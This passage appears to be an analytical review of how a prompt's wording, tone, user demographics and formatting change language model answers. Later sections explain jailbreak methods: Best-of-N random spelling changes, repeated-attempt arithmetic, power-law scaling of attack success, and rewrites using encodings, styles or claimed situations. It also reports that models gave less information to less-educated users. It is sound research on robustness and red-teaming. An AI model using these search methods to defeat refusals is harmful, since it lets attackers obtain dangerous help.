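Under Allen and Peterson's rule, a user's stated aim may affect how a model presents a finding but not the finding itself. The rule is sensible for a user's style too. A model might reasonably give a worried patient and a calm one different explanations, but the same symptoms should lead to the same advice about seeing a doctor. Several studies have found that models do not follow this rule.

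*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models did worse for users with less education or weaker English, and worst for those with both. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users. These results compare groups of users and do not isolate the effect of writing style.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots and added a new question to the end of each, as if the same user had asked it. The questions concerned medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The answers should not have depended on who was asking, but Llama 3 (70B) and Qwen3 (32B) answered differently depending on the user's background. In some of the five areas, the answers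 to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men. For the same symptoms, the models were more likely to advise Black users than White users to seek medical attention.

These figures show how often the researchers could detect a difference, and thousands of conversations per question let them detect very small ones. The average shifts by gender and ethnicity on the yes/no questions appear to be no more than about 0.1 in log odds, which would move a probability of 50% to about 52.5%. Kearney and colleagues also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence is most likely to show. The differences may not be due to style alone, because users from different groups may have discussed different subjects or mentioned their own background.

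Medical researchers have measured larger effects by rewriting descriptions of patients. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that changes of gender and style altered models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly compared five models with ten physicians. GPT-4o rewrote cases to change or remove the patient's gender, make the description more emotional and colloquial, or add hedging and anxiety. For each version, the models and physicians decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see someone in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The majority verdict of three physicians on the original case counted as the correct answer.

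GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original cases, and the physicians scored 90.5%. The emotional rewrites lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. Some of these rewrites may have changed the medical content of the cases, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. Averaged over all four kinds of rewrite, four of the five models lost 2.2 to 6.9 percentage points of accuracy on whether the patient could manage at home, while the physicians gained 0.5. The published figures for the fifth model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, are inconsistent on that decision. The table gives the average changes for the other two decisions, in percentage points.

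| | Test or referral | See someone in person |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −19.5 | −12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −15.6 | −16.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.4 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4o | −2.6 | −6.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Physicians | +1.4 | +0.5 |

The physicians were stable partly because the researchers kept only the cases on which the physicians' majority verdict was the same for both versions. That selection makes the models' losses harder to dismiss. Even so, Gourabathina and colleagues point out that an unchanged yes-or-no verdict does not prove that two descriptions are clinically equivalent. The models tested are also well behind current ones. MedGemma, which Google built for medical use, changed least but had the lowest accuracy on the original cases, so a stable model is not necessarily accurate.

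Before any rewriting, most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. One possible reason is that emotional accounts of symptoms in the training text tend to come before advice to see a doctor. A model that learned this pattern would be predicting text correctly, but a clinic that used the model for triage would book appointments for patients because of how they write.

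## How much ordinary rewording changes model behaviour

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that small formatting details, such as whether a prompt labels a text "Passage:" or "PASSAGE:", can greatly affect a model's answers. These details should not affect the answer, because they give no information about the writer or the task. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by 76 percentage points between two layouts of the same prompt. Later researchers have argued that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from how the answers are scored.

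### Changes of layout

The method of Sclar and colleagues, FormatSpread, treats a layout as a combination of small choices: the punctuation after each label, the spacing between fields, the use of capitals and the numbering of options. Replacing one common choice with another gives a new layout with the same content. The labels keep their wording, so the meaning cannot drift as it can in a paraphrase. The researchers took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, fixed the worked examples in each prompt, and sampled ten layouts per task. They then estimated the spread,

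spread = max *A*(*p*) − min *A*(*p*),

where *A*(*p*) is the model's accuracy with layout *p*.

Testing every layout on every question would take a lot of compute, so FormatSpread tests layouts on a few questions at a time. It uses half of these tests on the layouts most likely to be the best and half on those most likely to be the worst.

The median spread between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 points. For all the LLaMA-2 models, the spread was at least 15 points on a fifth of the tasks, and it persisted with larger models and more examples. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 layouts, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The ten-layout figures are lower bounds because trying more layouts can only widen the spread.

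Layout also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different layout. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, so giving every model the same prompt was not enough to make comparisons fair.

### How rigid scoring creates apparent sensitivity

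Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of the reported sensitivity to how answers are scored. In multiple-choice tests, a common method compares the probabilities that the model gives to the option labels, such as A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable label as the answer, without using the model's written reply. This works well if the model is about to write a letter. If the prompt leads it to start with "The" or to write out the option in full, all the letters may have tiny probabilities, and their ranking may be a poor guide to the model's answer. Other scorers search the reply for a fixed pattern and mark any reply without it wrong.

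The effect of a pattern-matching scorer is easy to calculate. If it never accepts a wrong answer but recognizes only a share *r* of the correct ones, then

measured accuracy = true accuracy × *r*.

Suppose a model answers 80% of multiple-choice questions correctly with either of two prompts. With the first prompt, it nearly always writes just a letter, and the scorer recognizes 95% of its correct answers. With the second, it often writes full sentences, and the scorer recognizes only 60%. The measured accuracies are 76% and 48%, although the model answered equally many questions correctly both times.

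Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o write 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions, the labelling of options and the way of asking for an answer. They tested seven models on six benchmarks and marked the replies both with the usual scorers and with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% by the usual scorer. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with that scorer and 0.5 points with Gemini. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the lowest score probably reflected almost none of the model's knowledge.

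Rules can work well if they cover enough ways of writing an answer. On a mathematics benchmark, measured sensitivity was about as low with a symbolic check as with the judge. Learned judges also make errors, but people who marked a sample of the answers mostly agreed with this judge. The choice of judge still had some effect. For Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 2 points when the model judged them itself and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini did.

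The main FormatSpread results also rely on option probabilities, so some of the spread may be an artefact of the scoring. Sclar and colleagues found even larger spreads when they scored replies by whether they began with the expected answer, which fits this explanation. But Hua and colleagues did not repeat the LLaMA-2 experiments, and the worked examples in those prompts should have shown the models how to write their answers. The two studies therefore don't show how much of the 76-point difference would remain with better scoring. A correct answer in the wrong form is also a real failure for a company whose software expects a single letter.

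### Averages can hide changed answers

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with each of two wordings, but gets ten right only with the first wording and another ten right only with the second. The average change in accuracy and the spread are both zero. Yet the rewording changes whether the model is right on 20 questions, and the model is right with both wordings on only 70.

The average change shows whether a kind of rewording helps or hurts overall, and the spread shows how much a benchmark score depends on the chosen prompt. Someone who needs one reliable answer cares more about whether the model would still be right with the worst wording. As testers add wordings, the share of questions that a model gets right with every wording can fall but not rise, even if the testers aren't looking for bad wordings.

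Hua and colleagues provide some evidence on individual questions. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. The last column of the table gives the share of questions the model got always right or always wrong. The other columns show how consistently the templates ranked a group of models, where 1 means that every template gave the same order. Each row compares the two scoring methods on the same models.

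| Benchmark | Ranking consistency, usual scorer | Ranking consistency, learned judge | Same mark on all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (very hard science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
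| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

Across all six benchmarks, 73% of questions received the same mark under every template, but on GPQA the mark changed for almost half of the questions. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal effect on correctness, which fits average scores better than individual questions. The models always chose the most probable word, so random sampling does not explain the changes, though inconsistent marking may account for a few. The high figure for GPQA might reflect guessing, since a small change in the prompt can switch a model's answer when it has no strong preference between two options.

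### Rewording the questions themselves

The 12 templates changed the instructions around each question but not the question. Rewording the question itself may have a larger effect on average accuracy. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) tested Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 300 questions from each of ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. Each model paraphrased the questions for the other and left the answer options unchanged. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points, or about 18 to 30 questions per set. The largest drop was Mistral's on ARC-Easy, from 84% to 74%.

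One possible explanation is that the models had seen the original questions in training and partly remembered the answers, though Navarro Carranza did not check the training data. Another is that some paraphrases were worse questions than the originals. The automatic checks required only that a paraphrase exist, differ from the original and not be much shorter, and a manual inspection found some that had added or lost information. The strict answer format may also have caused errors, so this experiment has the scoring problem too. The drops therefore seem to reflect a combination of new wording, faulty paraphrases and strict marking.

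In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, and tested 34 models. Scores fell significantly on the paraphrases, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. This stability is not surprising, because the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87% and most moderate losses would not change a model's rank.

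Lunardi and colleagues also took each model's most probable next token as its answer, which is close to the method Hua and colleagues criticize. Six of the models averaged 24%, about the level of chance, and their scores on each benchmark were almost identical. This would happen if the scorer recorded the same option for every question, which suggests that the test measured these models' answer format more than their knowledge.

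### Polite and rude prompts

Studies published between October 2025 and May 2026 have produced conflicting results on whether rude prompts help. In the first, Dobariya and Kumar tested GPT-4o on 50 questions, ten times in each tone. Its accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% with very polite prompts to 84.8% with very rude ones, a difference of about two questions. Eight of the ten comparisons between tones were statistically significant.

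Those tests treated the ten runs as the sample. Repeated runs average out the randomness in a model's choice of words, but they cannot show whether another 50 questions would give the same result. The uncertainty in the difference between two tones has roughly two parts:

variance ≈ *s*<sub>q</sub>² / *Q* + *s*<sub>r</sub>² / (*Q* × *R*)

Here *Q* is the number of questions, *R* is the number of runs, *s*<sub>q</sub> measures how much the effect of tone varies between questions, and *s*<sub>r</sub> measures how much it varies between runs. Adding runs reduces only the part of the standard error that comes from variation between runs. Suppose a rude tone corrected three answers out of 50 and made one wrong, a net gain of 4 percentage points. The standard error from the choice of questions would also be about 4 percentage points, however many runs were done.

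In a follow-up published in May 2026, Dobariya and Kumar retested GPT-4o on the same 50 questions. Accuracy no longer rose steadily with rudeness. Very rude prompts still did best, at 82.6%, but very polite ones came second at 82.2% and neutral ones last at 80.4%. They then tested four models on 570 questions from 57 subjects and added flattering and threatening prompts. The table gives the average accuracy for five of the seven tones.

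| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 72.6% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

No tone is best for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had its highest score with threats, and GPT-5-nano had its lowest. Scores varied between tones by about 2 points or less for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by 11 and 12 points for the other two models, which is too much for a few unusual questions to explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave effectively the same answers on every run, so its ten runs contained no more information than one. The researchers therefore compared its answers question by question, and found that it scored significantly worse with flattery, with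 threats and with strong rudeness than with a neutral tone.

GPT-5-nano's large drop on the harder questions also suggests that easy tests can hide the effect of tone. On the original 50 questions, it scored above 99% in every tone, which left almost no room for a difference to show. A developer who used only those questions might have concluded that tone didn't affect the model. Part of the drop could still come from scoring, because a reply that objected to the threat without giving a letter would presumably have counted as wrong.

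*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (December 2025) used 1,446 questions in six subjects and treated the questions as the sample, which is the better design. Rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, but the largest significant difference was only 3.2 points. Within single subjects, four of 54 comparisons between tones were significant at the 5% level, when about three would be expected by chance if tone had no effect. The study is therefore weak evidence that rudeness slightly worsens performance.

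Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, found that polite prompts improved the rated quality of replies by up to 11%. They scored 22,500 replies from five models on eight qualities, including clarity, depth and conciseness, but did not rate accuracy. A polite prompt could therefore raise the score for depth by drawing a fuller reply that was no more correct. Courteous or direct prompts did best in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish.

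The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both inexpensive models from 2025. Their results are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026, especially since models tested on the same questions reacted so differently.

### Medical students and models on reworded cases

A changed answer might do more harm in medical advice than on a benchmark. *The MedPerturb Dataset* compares people and models on 200 medical cases, which the researchers expanded to 800 texts. For half the cases, a language model swapped or removed the patient's gender, added hedging, or added exclamations and words such as "really". For the other half, GPT-4 turned each case into a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient, and then into a summary of what the patient had said.

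Three readers from a group of 36 medical students judged each text, though the study calls them clinicians. The students, GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, answered the same three questions about care as the physicians in the study by Gourabathina and colleagues. On the texts with changes of gender and style and their originals, the students recommended managing at home about 37 percentage points more often than the models, which almost never recommended it and almost always recommended a test or other resource.

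The study's claim that gender and style affected the models more than they affected the students rests on mutual information, a measure of how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the rewritten one. A serious drawback of this measure is that it can be low even when rewriting changes none of the answers. For example, a model that answers "no" to every case, before and after rewriting, has a mutual information of zero because its answers don't vary. The models' answers were often close to constant, so the models would have scored low even if rewriting had hardly affected them.

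Other results in the same study suggest that one kind of rewrite affected students more than models. On cancer cases, the majority answer among students about managing at home matched the majority answer among models 38% of the time. When the rewrite added exclamations and intensifiers, the two matched 94% of the time. Before the rewrite, most of the models recommended managing at home in hardly any of these cases, so the students' answers probably changed more. The later comparison by Gourabathina and colleagues is better evidence that style affects models more than people, because it measured accuracy directly. A smaller study by Alkaeed (2026), *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, adds little because it used older models and mixed ordinary rewording with deliberate attacks.

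Format changes affected the students more than the models. When the students read summaries instead of the original cases, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often and tests or other resources about 20% less often. The models' average recommendations hardly changed.

The students also appeared to reverse individual decisions more often than the models, but that comparison is less reliable. No student saw two versions of the same case, so some of the apparent reversals are differences of opinion between students. If each student had a 70% chance of recommending a test for a given case, two of them would disagree 42% of the time on identical text. The shift in the averages is harder to explain by differences of opinion, because disagreements in both directions tend to cancel out.

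The conversations and summaries may also have changed the medical content. The simulated patient answered only what the simulated doctor asked, so a symptom could be lost if no question touched on it. The students were a little more likely to recommend managing at home when the summary shared more of its words with the original case, which counts slightly against this explanation. But word overlap is a poor test of whether a summary has kept an important symptom. If important symptoms were lost, the students were right to respond to what remained, and the models' steady recommendations would be a case of over-invariance.

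## Adversarial prompts as wordings chosen by search

An ordinary user words a request once and takes the reply, but an attacker can word the same request a thousand ways and keep the one wording that gets an answer. That wording is an adversarial prompt because of how the attacker chose it, and it may look no different from the 999 that the model refused. Some attackers use the model's internal calculations to guide their search, but others need only its replies.

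Let *q*(*w*) be the probability that a model answers a harmful request when it is worded as *w*. If someone picks a wording at random, the probability of getting an answer is the average of *q*(*w*). An attacker who tries many wordings and keeps the best one can raise that probability close to the maximum of *q*(*w*).

A model can be nearly insensitive to wording on average and still be vulnerable to an attacker who searches for a wording that works. Suppose a model always refuses 999 of 1,000 wordings and always answers the other one. A random wording gets an answer 0.1% of the time, and swapping one random wording for another changes the model's decision in only 0.2% of cases. Yet an attacker who can try all 1,000 wordings is certain to succeed. The small average effects of tone measured on some models are therefore weak evidence of how well those models would resist a search.

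The worst wording is hard to predict. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) compared harmless paraphrases and found that the worst one was almost impossible to identify without the model, because different models did badly on different paraphrases. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) found a partial clue in the models' internal representations, where the worst paraphrase tended to lie further from the original query than two paraphrases of the query lay from each other. Larger distances went with larger drops in performance, but a distant paraphrase is also more likely to have changed the meaning, which could explain some of the drops. An attacker doesn't need such clues and can simply try the wordings.

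### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

For *p* = 0.001 and *N* = 1,000, this is about 63%. With 3,000 attempts it is about 95%.

The formula holds if the attacker draws a new random wording for each attempt, but it can be wrong if the attacker repeats the same wording. In the example above, an attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it 1,000 times succeeds only 0.1% of the time, because the wording either always works or never does. Picking a new random wording for each of the 1,000 attempts raises this to 63%, even though the chance of success on the first attempt is the same. Whenever wordings differ in their chance of success, trying many random wordings is more likely to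 succeed than repeating one chosen at random.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing a success rate over many tries with a single-try rate is like comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one. They also tested 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The average single-try success rate hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts became much more varied. A tester who looked only at the average would have missed this variation, which affects how much an attacker gains from trying again.

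A model with many users can face something like a search even if none of them is an attacker. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's reply shows a particular behaviour. For *n* queries with elicitation probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, the chance of at least one such reply is

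1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>).

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is again 63%, but a test of 1,000 such queries would find nothing 99.9% of the time. Jones and colleagues tried to predict what small tests miss by extrapolating from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. They used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous substances to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. In most of these tests, they measured how likely the model was to produce a particular phrase or keyword, which is quick to compute but only a rough proxy for a harmful answer.

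### The Best-of-N experiments

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested how often an attacker could get harmful replies by randomly changing a request's surface form. They altered the spelling and capitalization of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, while keeping them readable. They tried up to 10,000 versions of each request, stopping when a language model classified a reply as harmful. People then checked the flagged replies and counted partial answers as successes if they contained relevant information.

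Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of requests when each was tried once, unaltered, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none. With 10,000 altered versions of each request, the rates were 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 89% for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already answered 41% of the requests within 100 tries. These models are now obsolete, so the rates are of historical interest, but the experiments also show why the search worked.

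Some of the rise would have happened without any change of wording, because a model that samples its words at random may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Hughes and colleagues therefore submitted each unaltered request 500 times as a control. Altering the requests produced much higher success rates for the same number of tries. The rate was 24% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 3.5 times the control rate, and for another model it was 22 times the control rate.

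The control compares altered prompts only with the plain request, so it cannot separate two ways that altered spelling could help. It could make the attempts more varied, or it could raise the average chance of success, for instance because damaged text looks less like the requests that the model learned to refuse. Hughes and colleagues favour the first explanation, and their tests at temperature zero support it. At that setting the model almost always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so resubmitting the plain requests gained almost nothing. The altered versions still worked, with final success rates 0.7 to 28 percentage points lower than at the usual temperature.

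The wordings found by the search were unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted each successful prompt 100 times, they got a harmful reply between 15% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 46% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the time. Most of the successes on Gemini 1.5 Pro had taken more than 100 tries, so 15% is probably well above the chance for a typical altered version. The search had therefore found some wordings that were better than average and others that had succeeded by chance. The average mixes easy and hard requests, so it doesn't show how much of the search's success came from better wording and how much from luck.

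Asking models to compare lists of successful and unsuccessful versions did not reveal what distinguished them, and the researchers found no significant link between the kind of alteration and the subject of the request. But if one model needed many tries before it answered a request, other models usually did too, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

The experiments are good evidence that varying the wording helps an attacker more than chance alone, but they are not evidence that the attack works because of the model's useful responses to wording. Jargon can reveal a reader's expertise, but random capitals reveal almost nothing about the reader or the task. The attack does rely on one useful ability, reading misspelt text, because a model that could not understand the altered request could not answer it. But a model can understand a misspelt request without changing its decision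 about whether to answer.

### Why the average follows a power law

Hughes and colleagues found that success on most models fitted a simple curve,

−log(success rate) ≈ *a* × *N*<sup>−*b*</sup>,

where *a* and *b* are constants for each model. This is a power law, in which multiplying *N* by ten always has the same proportional effect. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left side fell from 0.89 at 100 tries to 0.25 at 10,000, or by nearly half for each tenfold increase. When most requests have succeeded, the left side is close to the share that have not.

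For a single request, the chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the average across requests can still follow a power law if the requests differ enough in difficulty.

The table illustrates this with a made-up set of 160 requests. For half of them, each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, and for the rest the chance is lower. The table gives the expected number of requests on which every attempt has failed.

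| Chance per try | Requests | After 10 tries | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 80 | 27.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 36.2 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 19.8 | 18.1 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| **All** | **160** | **103.9** | **52.6** | **26.3** | **12.7** | **3.7** |

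Each row falls quickly toward zero once there are enough tries to make a success likely. The total falls more slowly because there is always a harder group that has barely begun to fall. It roughly halves with each tenfold increase up to 10,000 tries, which is a power law with *b* of about 0.3.

After *N* tries, nearly all the requests with *p* well above 1/*N* have succeeded and nearly all those with *p* well below 1/*N* have not. The share remaining is therefore roughly the share of requests with *p* below 1/*N*. Schaeffer and colleagues made this exact. If the density of requests at small values of *p* is close to *C* × *p*<sup>*b*−1</sup>, then for large *N*

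share remaining ≈ *C* × Γ(*b*) × *N*<sup>−*b*</sup>,

where Γ is the gamma function, which only contributes a constant here. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies that very small success rates are common in this particular way.

The Best-of-N results fit this account. On individual requests, failure fell exponentially for every model. The average across requests followed a power law except on Llama 3 8B, where it fell faster. That model answered every request within the permitted number of tries, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average's fall.

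The same power law also describes models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems, so it is not in itself a sign of an attack. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that it may arise because test designers deliberately include a range of difficulty and because researchers are more likely to report striking patterns. If so, *b* depends on the testers' choice of requests as well as on the model.

### Where the power law breaks down

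Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this account to predict the results of large attacks from small ones. They assumed that the success rates of individual requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, which leads to a power law for large *N*. They tested three kinds of attack on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B with the same 159 requests. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12 points. It applied the formula for repeated attempts to each request's observed success rate, so it treated a request with no successes in 100 tries as one that would never succeed.

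The ranking of the attacks also depended on *N*. With one try each on GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a model trained to write adversarial text, but they overtook it by 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, the success rates were 93% for random changes and 75% for the trained model, as scored by one automated judge. A developer who defended only against the attack with the higher single-try rate would have missed the one that succeeded more often over many tries.

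Two other papers from 2026 dispute how far the power law extends. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derived a curve with an extra exponential factor:

share remaining ≈ constant × *N*<sup>−*ν*</sup> × e<sup>−*μN*</sup>

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, the constant *μ* is zero and the result is an ordinary power law. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of getting a harmful answer, *μ* is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. In their experiments on open models, the fall was slow for plain requests but much steeper when they added text designed to break the model's refusals. The added text seems to have left no requests safe enough to sustain a power law.

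In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argued that there was no fixed power law even before the exponential fall. He tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on up to 400 harmful requests. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 tries. He modeled the difficulty of requests with a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard cases than a beta distribution. Fitted to at most 100 variants per request, his model predicted the share of requests remaining at up to 10,000 variants to within a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models. Feng and colleagues' method was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

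Biroli attributes the final exponential fall to the limited number of requests in the test. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the others have succeeded, only its exponential curve is left. In the made-up example, the last group would be almost gone after a million tries. When Biroli took random subsets of his requests, the smaller ones left the predicted curve earlier, as expected if he is right. But he did not test the added text that Halder and colleagues used, so that text may still have caused a real change in their results.

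Biroli mostly added random noise to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the language model, which an ordinary attacker cannot do. He reports that the structure of his model also held for character-level changes to the text. Neither kind of change covers attackers who use each failure to adjust the next attempt. Their probability of success changes as they search, so a curve fitted to random attempts could underestimate the risk.

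Errors by the judge accumulate over repeated attempts too. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a request that the model always refuses still has a 63% chance of counting as a success within 1,000 tries. When people checked a sample of one model's replies in Biroli's study, they agreed with only 14% of his main judge's verdicts that a reply was harmful, compared with 79% of a stricter judge's. His predictions also held with the stricter judge's labels, but he warns that the fitted levels do not measure how often people would judge replies harmful. Hughes and colleagues checked the flagged replies to avoid counting false alarms, but the search had already stopped on the requests that produced them, so some of their success rates may be too low.

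## Refusals that fail when style or framing changes

The Best-of-N attack altered spelling and capitals at random. Other attackers rewrite a refused request in ways any reader would notice, such as putting it into code, turning it into a poem or adding a good reason for asking. Some of these rewrites change the meaning of the request more than others, and a model may be right to change its answer in response to a change in meaning.

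### Encoding, style and claimed situation

Take a question that is harmless coming from most people: how to open a front door without the key.

An encoding replaces the symbols in a question, for example by swapping each letter for the next one in the alphabet. Anyone who knows the code can recover the question exactly, so its meaning stays the same. A model that refuses the plain question should refuse the coded one too.

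A change of style keeps the request in ordinary language but gives it a different tone, such as frightened, flattering or poetic. Testers have to check whether this also changes the meaning. For example, a poem about a door that has forgotten its owner is vaguer than a question about a lock, and a frightened tone suggests an emergency.

Some rewordings add a claim about the writer's situation, such as that she is locked out of her own flat. If the claim is true, it matters, because a locksmith should help a tenant but not a burglar. A model that answers only the version with the claim may therefore be acting sensibly, but it usually can't check whether the claim is true.

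How much weight the claim deserves depends on who tends to make it. Suppose that 5% of the people who ask about the door are burglars, and that 40% of the others but only 10% of the burglars say they are locked out. Among the people who say so, the share of burglars is

0.05 × 0.1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 1.3%,

so the claim is reassuring. If burglars discover that it works and all start making it, the share rises to about 11.6%, more than twice the share among everyone who asks. The claim now counts against the person who makes it, but a model that learned from older text would still find it reassuring.

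Many real rewrites mix these changes. A request in dialect differs in surface form and often includes local customs and references, and *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (2026) aims to separate the two. Millions of people write in such dialects every day, so a model can't simply treat an unfamiliar dialect as a sign of an attack.

### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed the two most widely cited explanations of failed refusals. One is mismatched generalization. A model learns language from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it may understand a request in an unusual form without recognizing it as one to refuse.

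The other explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to help and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can strengthen the tendency to help. One early type of attack added harmless-looking instructions about how the reply should begin. The model followed them because training had penalized it for refusing harmless instructions. A reply that began by agreeing to help then tended to continue that way.

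The explanations lead to different predictions. If refusal training does not generalize to unusual text, attacks should work better the less they resemble the training examples, and training on more varied examples should make them less effective. If the objectives conflict, an attack in everyday prose should also work if it makes helping seem important enough.

Many attacks fit both explanations. For example, a frightened plea may be rare among refusal examples, and it is also a strong reason to help. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies claims of a research or teaching purpose as a case of competing objectives, but this leaves out the possibility that the claim is true and the model ought to help. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and notes that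 researchers still do not understand well why particular attacks succeed.

### Eleven styles on 16 models

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote 512 harmful requests from three test sets in eleven styles, including fearful, curious, polite and threatening. They made one set of rewrites with fixed templates and another with GPT-4.1, which had to change the style but keep the meaning. GPT-4.1 also judged whether the replies of 16 models were ethical. In the most extreme case, the attack success rate on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 7.0% for the plain requests to 64.5% for GPT-4.1's rewrites.

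The paper's first results table gives far higher success rates than its breakdown by style. The two are consistent only if a request counted as a success when any of its eleven versions worked, so the gain does not come from a single style. The table below averages the results over the 16 models.

| Test set | Plain request | GPT-4.1's rewrites | Range for single styles | Rewrites after neutralizing |
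|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 2.6% to 6.9% | 7.6% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 9.7% to 12.8% | 5.7% |
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 2.3% to 13.8% | 11.0% |

On HarmBench, the most successful style, curiosity, did only slightly better than the plain request, and most other styles did worse. Different requests succeed in different styles, so the headline gain again comes largely from searching over variants of each request.

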